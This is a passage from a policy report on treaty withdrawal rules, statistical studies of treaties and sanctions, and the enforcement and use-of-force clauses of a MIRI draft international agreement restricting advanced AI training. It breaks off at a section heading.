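| New START | 3 months | Extraordinary events |
| Landmine convention | 6 months | A full explanation; no exit takes effect while the state is in an armed conflict |
| Montreal Protocol | 1 year | None, but only after four years under its limits |

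Lawyers disagree about who may judge a state's reasons for leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. *What if Iran Withdraws from the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty?* (Joyner, 2012) describes Article X as a right to withdraw unilaterally. Bunn and Timerbaev, who helped negotiate the treaty for the United States and the Soviet Union, think the required statement of reasons suggests that the Security Council and the other parties may decide whether the reasons are good enough.

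The drafting history supports both readings. The clause begins with a sovereign right and then attaches conditions to it, which Nielsen and Simpson (2004) describe as an apparent compromise between the two superpowers. The dispute matters less than it seems, because the Council can act without Article X and is limited mainly by the veto. Bunn and Rhinelander (2005), in *The Right to Withdraw from the NPT*, point out that the UN Charter already lets the Council respond to any withdrawal that could threaten peace.

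### North Korea's exit

North Korea is the only state that has announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In its notice of 12 March 1993, it cited a joint American and South Korean military exercise and the IAEA's demand for a special inspection. In May the Security Council asked it to reconsider, with China and Pakistan abstaining. American and North Korean diplomats met in New York, and North Korea suspended its withdrawal on 11 June, one day before it would have taken effect.

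The notice period gave diplomats time to negotiate, and the next year the two countries reached a broader agreement. North Korea froze its plutonium production in return for fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors. Inspectors monitored about 8,000 used fuel rods, which contained enough plutonium for several bombs.

The bargain collapsed after the United States accused North Korea in October 2002 of secretly working on uranium enrichment. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December. On 10 January 2003 it announced that it was ending the suspension and would leave the treaty the next day, since it had served all but one day of its notice. Bunn and Rhinelander note in *NPT Withdrawal* that this left the Council a single day to respond. In April the Council's members expressed concern but took no action. North Korea extracted plutonium from the rods and tested its first bomb in October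 2006.

The objection to North Korea's calculation of its notice period is that the Non-Proliferation Treaty has no procedure for pausing a notice, so the country should have started a new one. According to the Arms Control Association, the other parties do not recognise the withdrawal as legally valid. However, they have never made a collective decision on it. At a meeting in 2003, the chairman avoided the question by keeping North Korea's nameplate himself, and the UN still includes the country in its current count of 191 parties.

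If North Korea never left the Non-Proliferation Treaty, each of its six nuclear tests broke it. But even if the announcement of January 2003 only started a new three-month notice period, North Korea would have been out by that April, more than three years before its first test. The Security Council responded to that test by demanding that North Korea retract its announcement of withdrawal, but did not settle whether it had left.

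North Korea is also an imperfect example of a state using membership to obtain technology. Soviet institutes had trained its scientists, but the country built the reactor and plutonium plant at Yongbyon largely by itself, and it never received the promised power reactors. Iran's programme used more foreign equipment, although much of it came from Khan's network rather than lawful trade. If Iran gave notice of withdrawal now, it could cite the bombing of its safeguarded plants, which is more obviously an extraordinary event than anything North Korea named.

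### Leaving because the other side cheated

A state can also leave a treaty in response to another party's violation. Under a rule codified in the Vienna Convention, a state may suspend or end a two-party treaty if the other side commits a material breach. On 1 February 2019 the United States suspended its obligations under the INF Treaty and gave six months' notice of withdrawal, citing Russia's 9M729 missile. Russia suspended its own obligations the next day, and the treaty ended on 2 August.

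Iklé thought this kind of response too weak to deter violations. It freed the United States to build the same missiles but did not make Russia worse off than if it had never signed. Restoring the balance also took time, because Russia had its missile ready and the United States did not. The Pentagon tested a land-based cruise missile 16 days after the treaty ended, but the US Army did not send a launcher for such weapons abroad until April 2024, when it sent one to the Philippines.

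American officials had a second reason to leave the INF Treaty, because China had never joined and had built a large force of missiles in the range the treaty banned. The United States might have tried harder to save the treaty if China had been a party. A violation can thus give a government an excuse to leave a treaty it dislikes for other reasons.

Withdrawal makes even less sense as a remedy for another member's violation when a treaty has many members. A state that left the Chemical Weapons Convention in protest at Syria's gas attacks would have gained the right to make nerve agents without protecting anyone in Syria.

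### How New START ended

When New START failed, no one had the authority to decide whether Russia had broken it. In January 2023 the United States declared Russia non-compliant for refusing to let inspections resume. Three weeks later President Putin suspended Russia's participation, mainly because of American support for Ukraine. The treaty allowed withdrawal but did not mention suspension. The United States called the suspension legally invalid and responded by withholding its own data and notifications.

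Suspension suited Russia better than withdrawal. Russia no longer had to admit inspectors, but it said it would keep to the numerical limits, which gave the United States a reason to do the same. The treaty also had only three years left to run, so each side had less reason to protect it.

The treaty allowed only one extension, which the parties had used in 2021, so it expired on 5 February 2026. Russia had offered to keep to the treaty's main limits for another year if the United States did the same. Besides the cap on warheads, these included a limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers on each side, according to VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm*. The American government did not accept the offer. The Russian newspaper Kommersant reports that the government did not want to limit its arsenal while China was expanding its own, and that it will consider a new agreement only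 if China takes part.

China has little reason to accept limits. It has more than 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia each have more than 5,000, according to Daily Sabah's *Trump, Xi, Putin end historic trilateral with 'peace declaration'*. Equal limits near New START's level would allow China to expand its arsenal, while a freeze would keep it much smaller than the other two.

Two days after New START expired, *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentioned a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. If the deal existed, it did not lead to negotiations. According to Kommersant, by October the United States and Russia had no treaty, informal understanding or talks on limiting their arsenals, for the first time since the 1970s. A few Cold War agreements remain, such as one from 1971 on reducing the risk of accidental nuclear war. They help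 prevent misunderstandings but do not restrict the number of weapons.

The declaration that the American, Chinese and Russian leaders issued in November adds very little. It set no timetable for the promised dialogue on nuclear risks, and Putin said it would not force countries to comply, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

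Cost, factory capacity and each side's expectation that the other would respond in kind are now the main restraints on the two arsenals. New missiles and submarines take years to build. But both countries could load stored warheads onto existing missiles much sooner, and neither can inspect the other's missiles to check whether it has done so.

### Landmines and a changed threat

The 1997 landmine convention bans the use, production and stockpiling of anti-personnel mines. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left it in December 2025, Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February. None of the five accused another party of cheating. All of them border Russia, which never joined and has laid mines on a large scale in Ukraine. Their governments said the military threat had grown and they needed mines to slow an invasion.

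The withdrawing states gave the required six months' notice, explained their reasons and faced no formal penalty. Their withdrawals were lawful, and critics attacked them mainly on humanitarian grounds, since mines go on killing civilians long after a war. The withdrawals also showed that a ban is weak when it binds a country but not the neighbour it fears. Finland had destroyed about a million mines after joining in 2012, so it now has to pay to replace them.

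Ukraine could not leave in the same way because the convention delays withdrawal by any state in an armed conflict until the conflict ends. The drafters wanted the ban to hold in war, when governments are most tempted to break it. In July 2025 Ukraine instead announced that it was suspending the convention, a step the text does not provide for, and several parties objected. Ukraine had no lawful way out under the strict exit clause, but the clause did not keep it under the ban in practice.

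### Proposals to make leaving less attractive

Since 2003, governments and former officials have proposed ways to stop states from abusing the right to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Most accept that the right exists. In 2005, Sally Horn, an American official, told the other parties that withdrawal "remains a sovereign right", according to an account published by the Carnegie Endowment. She also listed ways to respond to misuse of that right.

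**Liability for earlier breaches.** A state that left would remain responsible for any violation it committed as a party, as is already the case under international law. Under the Vienna Convention, ending a treaty does not cancel obligations that arose while it was in force, and in 2009 the Security Council affirmed this principle for the Non-Proliferation Treaty in Resolution 1887. In 1990 a tribunal found that France had broken a commitment to New Zealand that had since expired, but New Zealand got little more than the finding. Such a judgment is unlikely to deter a government that is building a bomb very much.

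**Return of supplied equipment.** Suppliers would write into their contracts a right to take back what they sold. American law has required such a right in nuclear cooperation agreements since 1978, and the IAEA's Board has a similar power over what the agency supplied. Resolution 1887 encourages other exporters to do the same but does not require it. The right can be hard to enforce, because a large reactor that has been running for years is too radioactive to ship home, and a government that has just left the treaty may refuse to give it up. Fresh fuel is easier to remove, and a supplier can stop sending more.

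**Continued inspections.** The standard safeguards agreement ends when a state leaves the treaty. The Vienna Group of Ten's *Addressing "Vienna issues"* (2024), a working paper by eleven governments despite the group's name, argues that material, equipment and technology obtained under the treaty must stay under safeguards after withdrawal. Older agreements that cover particular plants already work this way, including some accepted by India, Israel and Pakistan, which never joined the treaty. But no rule requires lasting inspections of everything a departing state has built. Of the four ideas, this one would probably help most, because inspectors could still give warning if the state began to make material for a bomb.

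**Automatic review by the Security Council.** In Resolution 1887 the Council promised to address any notice of withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty "without delay", but did not say what it would do. The promise is untested because no state has given notice since. Goldschmidt wanted a binding resolution under which withdrawal by a state already found in non-compliance would automatically count as a threat to peace. The state would then have to give up the equipment and material it had received. The Council has never adopted such a resolution. Ford, a former American official, observes that the failure to act on withdrawal has not been due to a lack of ideas.

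### Why an easy exit helps a treaty to start

The case against stricter rules is that a state may refuse to join a treaty that it cannot leave. The drafters of the Non-Proliferation Treaty took this risk seriously. Nielsen and Simpson write that they had to satisfy Italy and West Germany, which worried that NATO might dissolve and wanted to keep the option of a shared nuclear force. Both countries could have built bombs, so a treaty without them would have been much less useful. Finland might likewise have stayed out of the landmine convention if it had expected to remain bound whatever Russia did.

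Stricter exit rules also give each government more reason to bargain hard over the other terms, as Fearon's argument about lasting agreements implies. A state that cannot leave may stay and cheat, which gives the other parties less warning than a public notice of withdrawal.

These arguments are strong against abolishing the right to withdraw, but much weaker against return clauses and continued inspections, which let a state leave but stop it from keeping the benefits of membership without controls. A state that wants reactors only for civilian use loses little by accepting them. Many non-aligned governments still see any tightening of the rules as a new burden on states without nuclear weapons, while the nuclear powers neglect their own promise to disarm. The complaint is fair, but a bomb built with imported equipment would endanger non-aligned states too.

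### The 2026 review conference

The treaty's parties had a chance to adopt some of these measures at their review conference in New York, from 27 April to 22 May 2026. Twelve governments, including Australia, Germany, Japan, Nigeria and Türkiye, put forward a package in the Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Initiative's *Recommendations for consideration by the 2026 Review Conference of the Parties* (2026). It covered liability, safeguards after withdrawal and a right to the return of supplies. The wording on supplies closely follows Resolution 1887, which suggests that the debate has moved little in 17 years. The Vienna Group also submitted a new paper on discouraging withdrawal.

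The 2026 NPT Review Conference was the third in a row to end without an agreed document. According to Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, the main dispute was over a sentence saying that Iran can never seek nuclear weapons. Before the conference ended, its president had already dropped a paragraph on North Korea's nuclear programme, apparently because Russia objected. An earlier draft had included regret over the suspension of New START and a request that the United States and Russia keep to its limits voluntarily. *One Day To Go* (Elbahtimy, 2026) reports that the draft of 21 May removed every reference to New START.

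The proposals on withdrawal therefore have no more authority than they had before the conference. The parties will hold their next preparatory meeting in 2028 and their next review conference in 2031.

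## What statistical studies show about treaties and sanctions

Nearly every state has joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and few of the members that promised not to acquire nuclear weapons have tried to build any. According to CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, no country has produced a bomb while under the treaty and its safeguards. But most members may never have wanted one, an objection that Downs and colleagues raised to compliance figures in general. To measure a treaty's effect, researchers have to estimate what its members would have done without it.

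### Why members differ from non-members

The states that join a treaty tend to be those with the least to give up. In *Legalizing Nuclear Abandonment*, Fuhrmann and Li examined all 109 states eligible for the regional treaties that ban nuclear weapons from areas such as Latin America and Africa. States with military conflicts or nuclear resources, which have the most reason or ability to build a bomb, were less likely to ratify.

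An invented example shows how badly this can mislead. Of 200 states, 150 have little interest in a bomb and 50 are tempted. Over a decade, 1 percent of the uninterested states and 20 percent of the tempted ones start a weapons programme. Then 135 uninterested states and 10 tempted ones join a treaty that has no effect on any state's behaviour.

| | Members | Programmes among them | Non-members | Programmes among them |
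|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uninterested | 135 | 1.35 | 15 | 0.15 |
| Tempted | 10 | 2 | 40 | 8 |
| All | 145 | 3.35 (2.3%) | 55 | 8.15 (14.8%) |

Programmes are more than six times as common outside the treaty as inside it, although the treaty has no effect. The usual correction is matching, which compares each member with a similar non-member. In the example, 20 percent of the tempted states start a programme whether or not they are members, so a matched comparison correctly shows no effect.

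In practice, researchers cannot observe temptation directly. They infer it from evidence such as rivalries, past wars and reactors, and governments that want a bomb try to hide it. Suppose that the leaders of 25 of the 50 tempted states have secretly decided to seek a bomb, and that 35 percent of these states start a programme, against 5 percent of the other 25. If only 2 of the 10 tempted members have such leaders, the rate is 11 percent among tempted members and about 22 percent among tempted non-members. Matching would then suggest that the treaty halves the rate at which tempted states start programmes, even though it has no effect.

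Researchers could measure a treaty's effect by randomly assigning countries to join it, but no government would agree to that. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* therefore suggests that the treaty's effect may be a "fundamentally unidentified question", a term the economists Joshua Angrist and Jörn-Steffen Pischke use for a question that no method can answer with the available data.

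### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The best-known attempt to correct for selection is Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu's "Do Arms Control Treaties Work?" (2016). They counted 13 earlier statistical studies of Non-Proliferation Treaty membership and the spread of nuclear weapons. Six found less proliferation among members, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship.

Fuhrmann and Lupu worked with country-years, so Brazil in 1980 and Brazil in 1981 are separate observations. They estimated how likely each country was to have ratified the treaty by a given year, then paired members with non-members that had similar estimates and circumstances. In the matched sample, a non-member had a 6.65 percent chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year. The chance for a member was 1.14 percent, about five-sixths lower.

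That is a large effect. If the two rates held for 190 states, about two would be pursuing a bomb in a typical year instead of about thirteen. The rates may not hold, since a matched sample does not represent the whole world. As in the example above, the main weakness is that the model may not account for what leaders privately want. Fuhrmann and Lupu found that a hidden factor would have to be quite strong to reverse their result. It is therefore hard to believe that the treaty does nothing, but the true effect could still be a good deal smaller than five-sixths.

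Weapons programmes are also few and secret, so a study's results can depend on how it dates a handful of them. Iraq, for example, joined the treaty at the start. Some scholars date its pursuit of a bomb from the 1970s, but Braut-Hegghammer dates its weapons programme from after the Osirak raid. In a sample of about a dozen programmes, redating two changes about a sixth of the evidence.

More recent data are of little use because hardly any non-members are left to compare. China and France joined in 1992, Argentina in 1995 and Brazil in 1998. Repeating the study for the years since 2000 would mean comparing almost the whole world with a few unusual countries, such as India and Israel.

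Another study of proliferation, summarised by George Washington University's Rising Powers Initiative, separately estimates the chances that a state will start a programme, finish it or give it up. It finds that the treaty and the institutions around it discourage states from starting, but that states with an existing programme become less likely to abandon it. The second result may be due to selection. If the treaty deters half-hearted governments, those that start anyway are the most determined and would have been hard to stop in any case.

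The same study finds that states with the technical means to build a bomb are more likely to pursue one, but also more likely to stop, because they could easily restart. A government that gives up a programme but keeps its engineers and equipment has therefore conceded less than it seems.

None of these studies measures whether diplomats at a conference can agree on a document. *The NPT Is Dead, Long Live the NPT!* (Horovitz and Schneider, 2026) rejects the warning that another failed review conference would be catastrophic for the treaty. The statistics neither support nor contradict this view, because three review conferences in a row had never failed before.

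### Treaties in general

The broadest evidence comes from Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022), in *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*. They screened 24,096 records and found 224 studies that measured a treaty's effects. They could combine results from 82 of these studies, which provided 199 estimates for 53 treaties.

The studies measured outcomes as different as trade flows, torture and air pollution, so Hoffman and colleagues put the results on one scale by converting each to a Z-statistic. This is the estimated effect divided by its standard error, a measure of how uncertain the estimate is. If one treaty is estimated to cut pollution by 10 percent, with a standard error of 5 percentage points, and another by 1 percent, with a standard error of 0.5 points, both have a Z of 2. The Z-statistic therefore shows how clearly an effect stands out from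 chance, but it is a poor guide to how much good the treaty did.

Treaties on trade and finance had clear positive effects, but those on the environment, human rights, humanitarian problems, maritime matters and security had no measurable effect on average. When the magazine Nautilus asked Mathieu Poirier, one of the researchers, whether international treaties work, he answered "Not really." In a more careful policy summary, *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman write that many treaties outside trade have either failed or not been studied rigorously enough to show a benefit.

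Some treaties were even associated with harm. For example, child labour rose among parties to the Convention on the Rights of the Child. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments sign such treaties for diplomatic credit and face few consequences if they ignore them. This is selection in the other direction, with some of the worst offenders joining. The child labour finding is also fragile because every UN member except the United States has ratified the convention, which leaves almost no countries to compare the parties with.

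Hoffman and colleagues compared four design features of treaties outside trade and finance: transparency (sharing information), oversight (monitoring), complaint procedures, and enforcement (penalties such as financial sanctions or expulsion from the treaty body). Only enforcement was associated with better results. This supports the enforcement school, but it does not show that a treaty can do without inspectors, since imposing a penalty requires evidence of a violation.

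But the finding rests on very few treaties. *More harm than good*, an article about the study in the Indian magazine Down To Earth, counts enforcement mechanisms in 9 of the 20 trade and finance treaties, 2 of the 5 environmental ones and none of the other 28. If that count is right, the comparison outside trade and finance is between two environmental treaties with enforcement mechanisms and 31 treaties without them. Enforcement clauses did not help every environmental treaty. Under the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases, a country that missed its target had to make up the shortfall in the next period, plus 30 percent. Canada was heading for a large shortfall and announced in 2011 that it was leaving.

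No security treaty in the sample had an enforcement mechanism, so the study cannot compare security treaties that have penalties with those that lack them. It also left out treaties between only two countries, such as SALT, the INF Treaty and New START. Poirier and Hoffman nevertheless conclude that future treaties outside trade and finance are unlikely to be worth the effort without enforcement. For security treaties, this conclusion goes further than their evidence. The Non-Proliferation Treaty itself contains no penalties, and Fuhrmann and Lupu's result suggests that it has worked fairly well, though perhaps with help from the threats Miller describes, which are discussed below.

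Two other results are more encouraging for small groups of states. Effects tended to shrink as the number of countries negotiating a treaty grew, possibly because consensus among many governments waters down the text. This result is hard to separate from subject matter, however, since many of the smaller forums were economic organisations dealing with trade. Effects were also larger when researchers measured them from signature rather than from ratification or entry into force.

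### Counting successful sanctions

Researchers have studied sanctions for longer than they have studied treaty design, and they still disagree about how often sanctions work. Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Ann Elliott collected 115 cases from 1914 to 1990 and counted 40 successes, a little over a third. They scored each case from 1 to 4 on how far the target did what the sanctioning government wanted, and from 1 to 4 on how much the sanctions contributed. They then multiplied the two scores and counted a product of 9 or more as a success. A case could therefore qualify with a 3 on each scale, which meant that the result was partial and the sanctions had contributed modestly to it.

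In December 1990, Hufbauer and Schott told Congress that sanctions would probably make Iraq leave Kuwait within one or two years. The war began the next month, before their prediction could be tested.

Pape (1997), in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*, went through the 40 successes again and accepted five.

| Pape's verdict | Cases |
|---|---|
| Force, used directly or indirectly, settled the dispute | 18 |
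| No evidence that the target made the concession | 8 |
| Not a case of economic sanctions | 6 |
| Impossible to decide | 3 |
| Success for sanctions | 5 |

Five successes out of 115 is about 4 percent. Pape thinks the rate is low because nationalism makes people willing to endure hardship, modern governments can find substitutes for lost imports, and unpopular rulers can shift the costs onto their opponents. Iraq in the 1990s fits the last point well.

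Pape's strictest decision was to remove the 18 cases that involved force. He was right to do so, because he wanted to know whether sanctions work on their own. But governments often combine sanctions with military threats, and the sanctions may still have helped in cases where both played a part. Pape also left out trade disputes, where economic pressure is routine. Elliott defended the original study in the same journal in 1998, and Pape answered in *Why Economic Sanctions Still Do Not Work*.

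Drury (1998), in *Revisiting Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, reanalysed the data with a method suited to ranked outcome categories and found other flaws, serious enough to affect the policy advice that Hufbauer and his colleagues drew from them. The third edition of *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues, 2007) expanded the analysis to 174 case studies, and the overall success rate stayed at about a third. Pape's objection concerns what counts as a success, so a larger sample does not settle it.

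The Washington research institute CNAS (2019) describes an academic consensus that ordinary trade and financial sanctions produce some meaningful change about 40 percent of the time, and that most narrower measures, such as bans on luxury goods, do so about 20 percent of the time. "Consensus" seems too strong given the dispute over Pape's recount, and "some meaningful change" is a much lower bar than ending a weapons programme. The 20 percent figure is still relevant to the early UN sanctions on North Korea.

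### Threats that nobody had to carry out

All these counts include only sanctions that governments imposed. Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, argues that for nuclear weapons this misses most of the successes. Leaders who expect sanctions that would badly hurt their country never start a programme, so no one imposes any. The governments that go ahead are those with the least to lose from sanctions, and sanctions fail against them.

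Suppose ten governments are considering building a nuclear bomb. Eight depend heavily on American trade and protection, and drop the idea because of the threat of sanctions. The other two are isolated, start building, and continue despite sanctions. Counting only imposed sanctions gives no successes in two cases, even though the threat of sanctions stopped eight of the ten governments.

Miller tests the argument on a global sample of countries from 1950 to 2000 and a new list of American sanctions against nuclear programmes. He treats the late 1970s as the turning point because Congress had begun to pass laws cutting off aid to countries that imported equipment for enriching uranium or extracting plutonium, which made the threat of sanctions believable. After that, states that depended on the United States for trade and security were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons, but American sanctions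 mostly failed to stop programmes already under way. In his doctoral thesis, *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation* (Miller, 2014), he concludes that deterrence by sanctions largely explains why fewer states have sought the bomb since then.

Nearly a dozen countries started weapons programmes between 1960 and 1980, but only a couple did in the following three decades or so, according to *Nicholas Miller*, a Brown University profile of the researcher written when he had just finished his thesis. The rate fell from roughly one new programme every two years to one every fifteen or more.

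A few dependent states had already started nuclear weapons programmes when the threat of sanctions became serious. South Korea arranged to buy a French plant for extracting plutonium but cancelled the purchase in 1976, after the United States put a reactor loan and the alliance in doubt. Taiwan also gave way to American pressure. Miller argues that such governments had underestimated the risk of sanctions when they began. Threats can therefore stop an existing programme, but mainly when the target is dependent and has underestimated that risk.

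The threat of sanctions can fail when it loses credibility, as it did with Pakistan. The United States cut off aid in 1979 over Pakistan's enrichment plant. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, Washington wanted Pakistan's help and in 1981 agreed on a new aid package worth $3.2 billion. Pakistan accepted the aid and continued its nuclear programme.

The weak point in Miller's argument is that nobody can observe a programme that a government decided not to start. In the example, perhaps only two of the eight dependent governments would have gone ahead, in which case the threat stopped two programmes out of four. States that depend on the United States also usually have its protection, so they have less need for a bomb. Miller's comparison over time partly deals with this, because many of the same countries already had American protection before the late 1970s, yet dependence restrained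 states less then. But in those years exporters of nuclear technology also began to coordinate their controls, and many more states joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Fuhrmann and Lupu credit the treaty with preventing much the same small number of programmes that Miller credits sanctions with preventing. Both probably contributed, but the data are too limited to show how much each did.

Specialists have received the argument well. In a roundtable published by ISSF, a forum for scholars of international security, Julia MacDonald calls the case for American sanctions in Miller's later book convincing. Miller himself sees limits on how long the method will last. He recommends that the United States offer prompt and meaningful sanctions relief once a country strikes a bargain, and that it put nuclear weapons ahead of other disputes with that country (Miller 2019). The Iran deal failed on both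 counts. Many Western banks stayed away even while the sanctions were lifted, and the United States left partly over Iran's missiles and its support for armed groups.

His data also end in 2000. If allies come to doubt American protection, they have less to lose by angering the United States and more reason to want their own weapons. In March 2025 Poland's prime minister, Donald Tusk, told parliament that Poland should pursue the most modern options, including some related to nuclear weapons. Poland has not started a programme, but a Polish leader would hardly have raised the subject thirty years earlier.

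### From 190 states to two

Researchers still disagree about how much the Non-Proliferation Treaty achieved, even though fifty years of data on 190 states give them up to 9,500 country-years to study. A rule for the United States and China, which lead the development of advanced AI, would produce almost no data, and a single violation would move the observed violation rate from zero to one state in two.

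Miller's findings apply least to the United States and China. Both already have large AI programmes, and neither depends on the other the way South Korea depended on the United States. The findings may apply better to other countries, because most of them rely on one of the two powers for protection, trade or chips. An American or Chinese threat to withdraw that support could plausibly stop such a country from starting a forbidden project, if the threat came early and the other power did not offer to replace what the country would lose.

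Nuclear and AI programmes also differ in pace. A treaty that prevents five-sixths of nuclear programmes is a great success, because the remaining violators usually need years to build a bomb, which gives other states time to respond. If a forbidden AI project took only months and its result could not be undone, the remaining sixth might matter more than all the projects the treaty had prevented.

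Hoffman and colleagues found that smaller negotiations produce better treaties, but they studied only treaties with more than two parties, so the finding may not apply to an agreement between two governments. The closest precedents for a deal between rivals of this size are the arms treaties that the United States made with the Soviet Union and then Russia, and there are too few of those for statistical analysis.

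## Enforcement clauses proposed for AI treaties

Most proposals for AI treaties cover thresholds and inspections at length but leave penalties for later. In 2023 Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil drafted *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence*, which would ban training runs above an agreed amount of computation. Its parties would prepare emergency plans and negotiate over an agency to enforce the cap, so the hardest questions would still be open after they had signed. The MIRI draft agreement is meant to answer those questions in its text, with articles on accusations and sanctions (Article XI), force (Article XII) and withdrawal (Article XV).

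### From accusation to sanctions

Article XI sets out a procedure for disputes between parties:

1. A party that suspects another notifies it, and also tells the Executive Council and the head of the technical body.
2. The accused party acknowledges the notice within 36 hours and explains itself within five days.
3. If the explanation does not settle the matter, the accuser can ask the Council to help. The Council may share information, ask the technical body for more, hold closed technical meetings or approve a challenge inspection.
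4. If the Council finds a violation, it can require extra monitoring, make the violator give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend force under Article XII.

Scher and colleagues modelled this on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which gives the accused party ten days to answer, but halved the time to five days because digital technology moves fast. By the estimates given earlier, a site with 100,000 H100s could perform about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP in five days, forty times the draft's limit. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP would take the same site about four months, so an exchange of letters and a 24-hour inspection would use little of that time. Delay is more likely after the inspection, because Article XI sets no deadline for the Council's finding.

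The power to take away hardware is an improvement on older treaties. Losing its vote did nothing to limit Syria's ability to make more chlorine bombs, whereas a violator that gave up 90,000 of its 100,000 chips would need 40 months for a training run that would otherwise take four. But the violator would have to hand over the chips, and the Council can only "call for" sanctions, which Article XI does not oblige any party to impose. Scher and colleagues suggest that the Council could take its recommendations to the UN, where the Security Council can make sanctions binding.

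### When a party may use force

Article XII authorises protective actions such as cyber sabotage, the seizure of chips and military strikes on AI hardware. A party may take them if it has "credible evidence" that a state or anyone else is violating the draft's main rules, or is about to, through activities aimed at superintelligence. The action must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort. Except in an emergency, the party first tries other measures, such as trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council.

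The attacker has to publish a statement when the operation starts, or as soon as security permits, giving the operation's purpose, the activities and equipment under attack, and the conditions that would end it. The attacker may not use the operation to overthrow a government, take territory or resources, or pursue wider military aims. It has to stop once the coalition certifies that the forbidden work has ceased, once the target has verifiably given up or destroyed the relevant chips, or once the attacker decides that the threat has passed. The other parties promise not to treat a measured action as aggression and not to retaliate. The Executive Council reviews each action afterwards and can use the measures in Article XI to punish any that was unnecessary, disproportionate or badly aimed.

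The phrase "aimed at" makes this partly a ban by purpose, and it has the usual difficulty of such bans. A company that exceeds the training limit to sell a better chatbot has broken the agreement but may have no interest in superintelligence. Other companies openly say they want to build AI that surpasses people at everything, so evidence of their aim would be easy to find, but it would be little help in judging how close they were to achieving it.

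Article XII's list of violations covers the articles on training, chips and research, but not Article X, which requires states to admit challenge inspectors. Refusing such an inspection is therefore not enough to justify force. This limit is wise, because Iraq obstructed inspectors even when it had no banned weapons to hide, although a state that was violating the treaty could use the limit to protect itself.

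Other safeguards are weaker than they look. Attackers have to minimise harm to civilians only "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements". The laws of war are stricter, since they forbid attacks on civilian property altogether, and a commercial data centre counts as civilian unless it contributes to military action. The publicity rule has a security exception that could last indefinitely. Sixteen years after Stuxnet was discovered, neither the United States nor Israel has officially admitted to it. Publicity can also make retaliation more likely. Israel's long silence about its raid on the Syrian reactor helped Assad to ignore the attack.

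### Who judges the evidence

Under Article XII, the state that wants to attack judges the evidence. It does not have to show that evidence to anyone before attacking or include it in the public statement. In a talk on the draft, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Aaron Scher acknowledges that harmless AI activity is difficult to tell from dangerous activity. A mistaken attack is therefore a serious possibility even if the attacker is honest.

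The requirement of proportionality would do little to prevent an attack. Suppose a government believes that a foreign project has a 10 percent chance of killing all eight billion people on Earth. The expected loss is 800 million lives. An air strike that would kill 10,000 people then saves lives on average if it has more than a 1 in 80,000 chance of preventing the disaster. Because the feared harm is so large, almost any attack passes this test. The restraint therefore has to come from the standard of evidence, and Article XII requires only that the evidence be credible.

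The Council reviews a bombing only after it has happened, and it decides by consensus. If the United States or China carried out the attack, that country could block any finding that the attack was wrong. The Council could therefore discipline a third country, but not the United States or China, the two most likely attackers.

An earlier version of the text, published in September 2025 on the website of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, gives other states slightly more say. An international agency called ISIA, rather than "the coalition", certifies that the dangerous work has ended, and the Council reports its review of each attack to a conference of all the parties. That article does not specify whether the conference could act on the report, but governments would at least hear the case, as the parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention did with the attacks in Syria. The conditions for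 using force are otherwise nearly identical. One sentence of the earlier text assigns verification that the threat is over to a body called AIAI, presumably by mistake, which could leave a state under attack unsure which body it had to satisfy.

### States that never joined

Article XII understandably applies to non-parties as well as parties, since a superintelligence built outside the agreement would be just as dangerous, but this does not work in law. The draft does not bind non-parties, so they cannot act "in violation of" its training limits. The parties also cannot give each other permission to attack a non-party, because under Article 103 of the UN Charter, a member's Charter duties, including the duty not to use force, override its duties under any other treaty.

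The draft relies on the right of self-defence in Article 51 and says that AI may require pre-emptive action. But a company training a model is not preparing an armed attack in any ordinary sense. It may intend no harm, and the danger is that it will lose control of the model. Even Schmitt's fairly loose test requires an enemy to be irrevocably committed to attacking. Lawyers would have to extend the right of self-defence well beyond what the United States claimed in Iran, where it could at least point to earlier fighting.

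Parties, unlike non-parties, have agreed to the clause, but it is doubtful how far a state can consent in advance to an attack on itself. The 1960 treaty that guaranteed the independence and constitution of Cyprus let Britain, Greece and Turkey each act alone with the "sole aim" of restoring the agreed order. Lawyers still argue about whether "action" included force. Turkey cited the treaty when it invaded in 1974, after a coup backed by the military rulers of Greece, and its troops still hold the north of the island. The MIRI draft forbids permanent occupation, but an occupier can stay for decades while calling its presence temporary.

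Article XII could change how other governments respond to an attack. Article I of the draft requires parties to "assist, or not impede, reasonable measures" against superintelligence projects in countries outside the treaty, according to MIRI's *Summary* of May 2026. If most of the world had signed, few governments would be willing to defend the target or punish the attacker.

A Security Council resolution under Chapter VII would be a much firmer legal basis. If the United States and China both wanted one, they would need seven more votes and no veto from Britain, France or Russia. They could seek it when the agreement was signed, before anyone knew who would be accused, much as Goldschmidt proposed for nuclear cases. Scher and colleagues cite Chapter VII as a precedent for Article XII, but under Chapter VII a majority of the Council has to decide first.

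### When the accused is the United States or China

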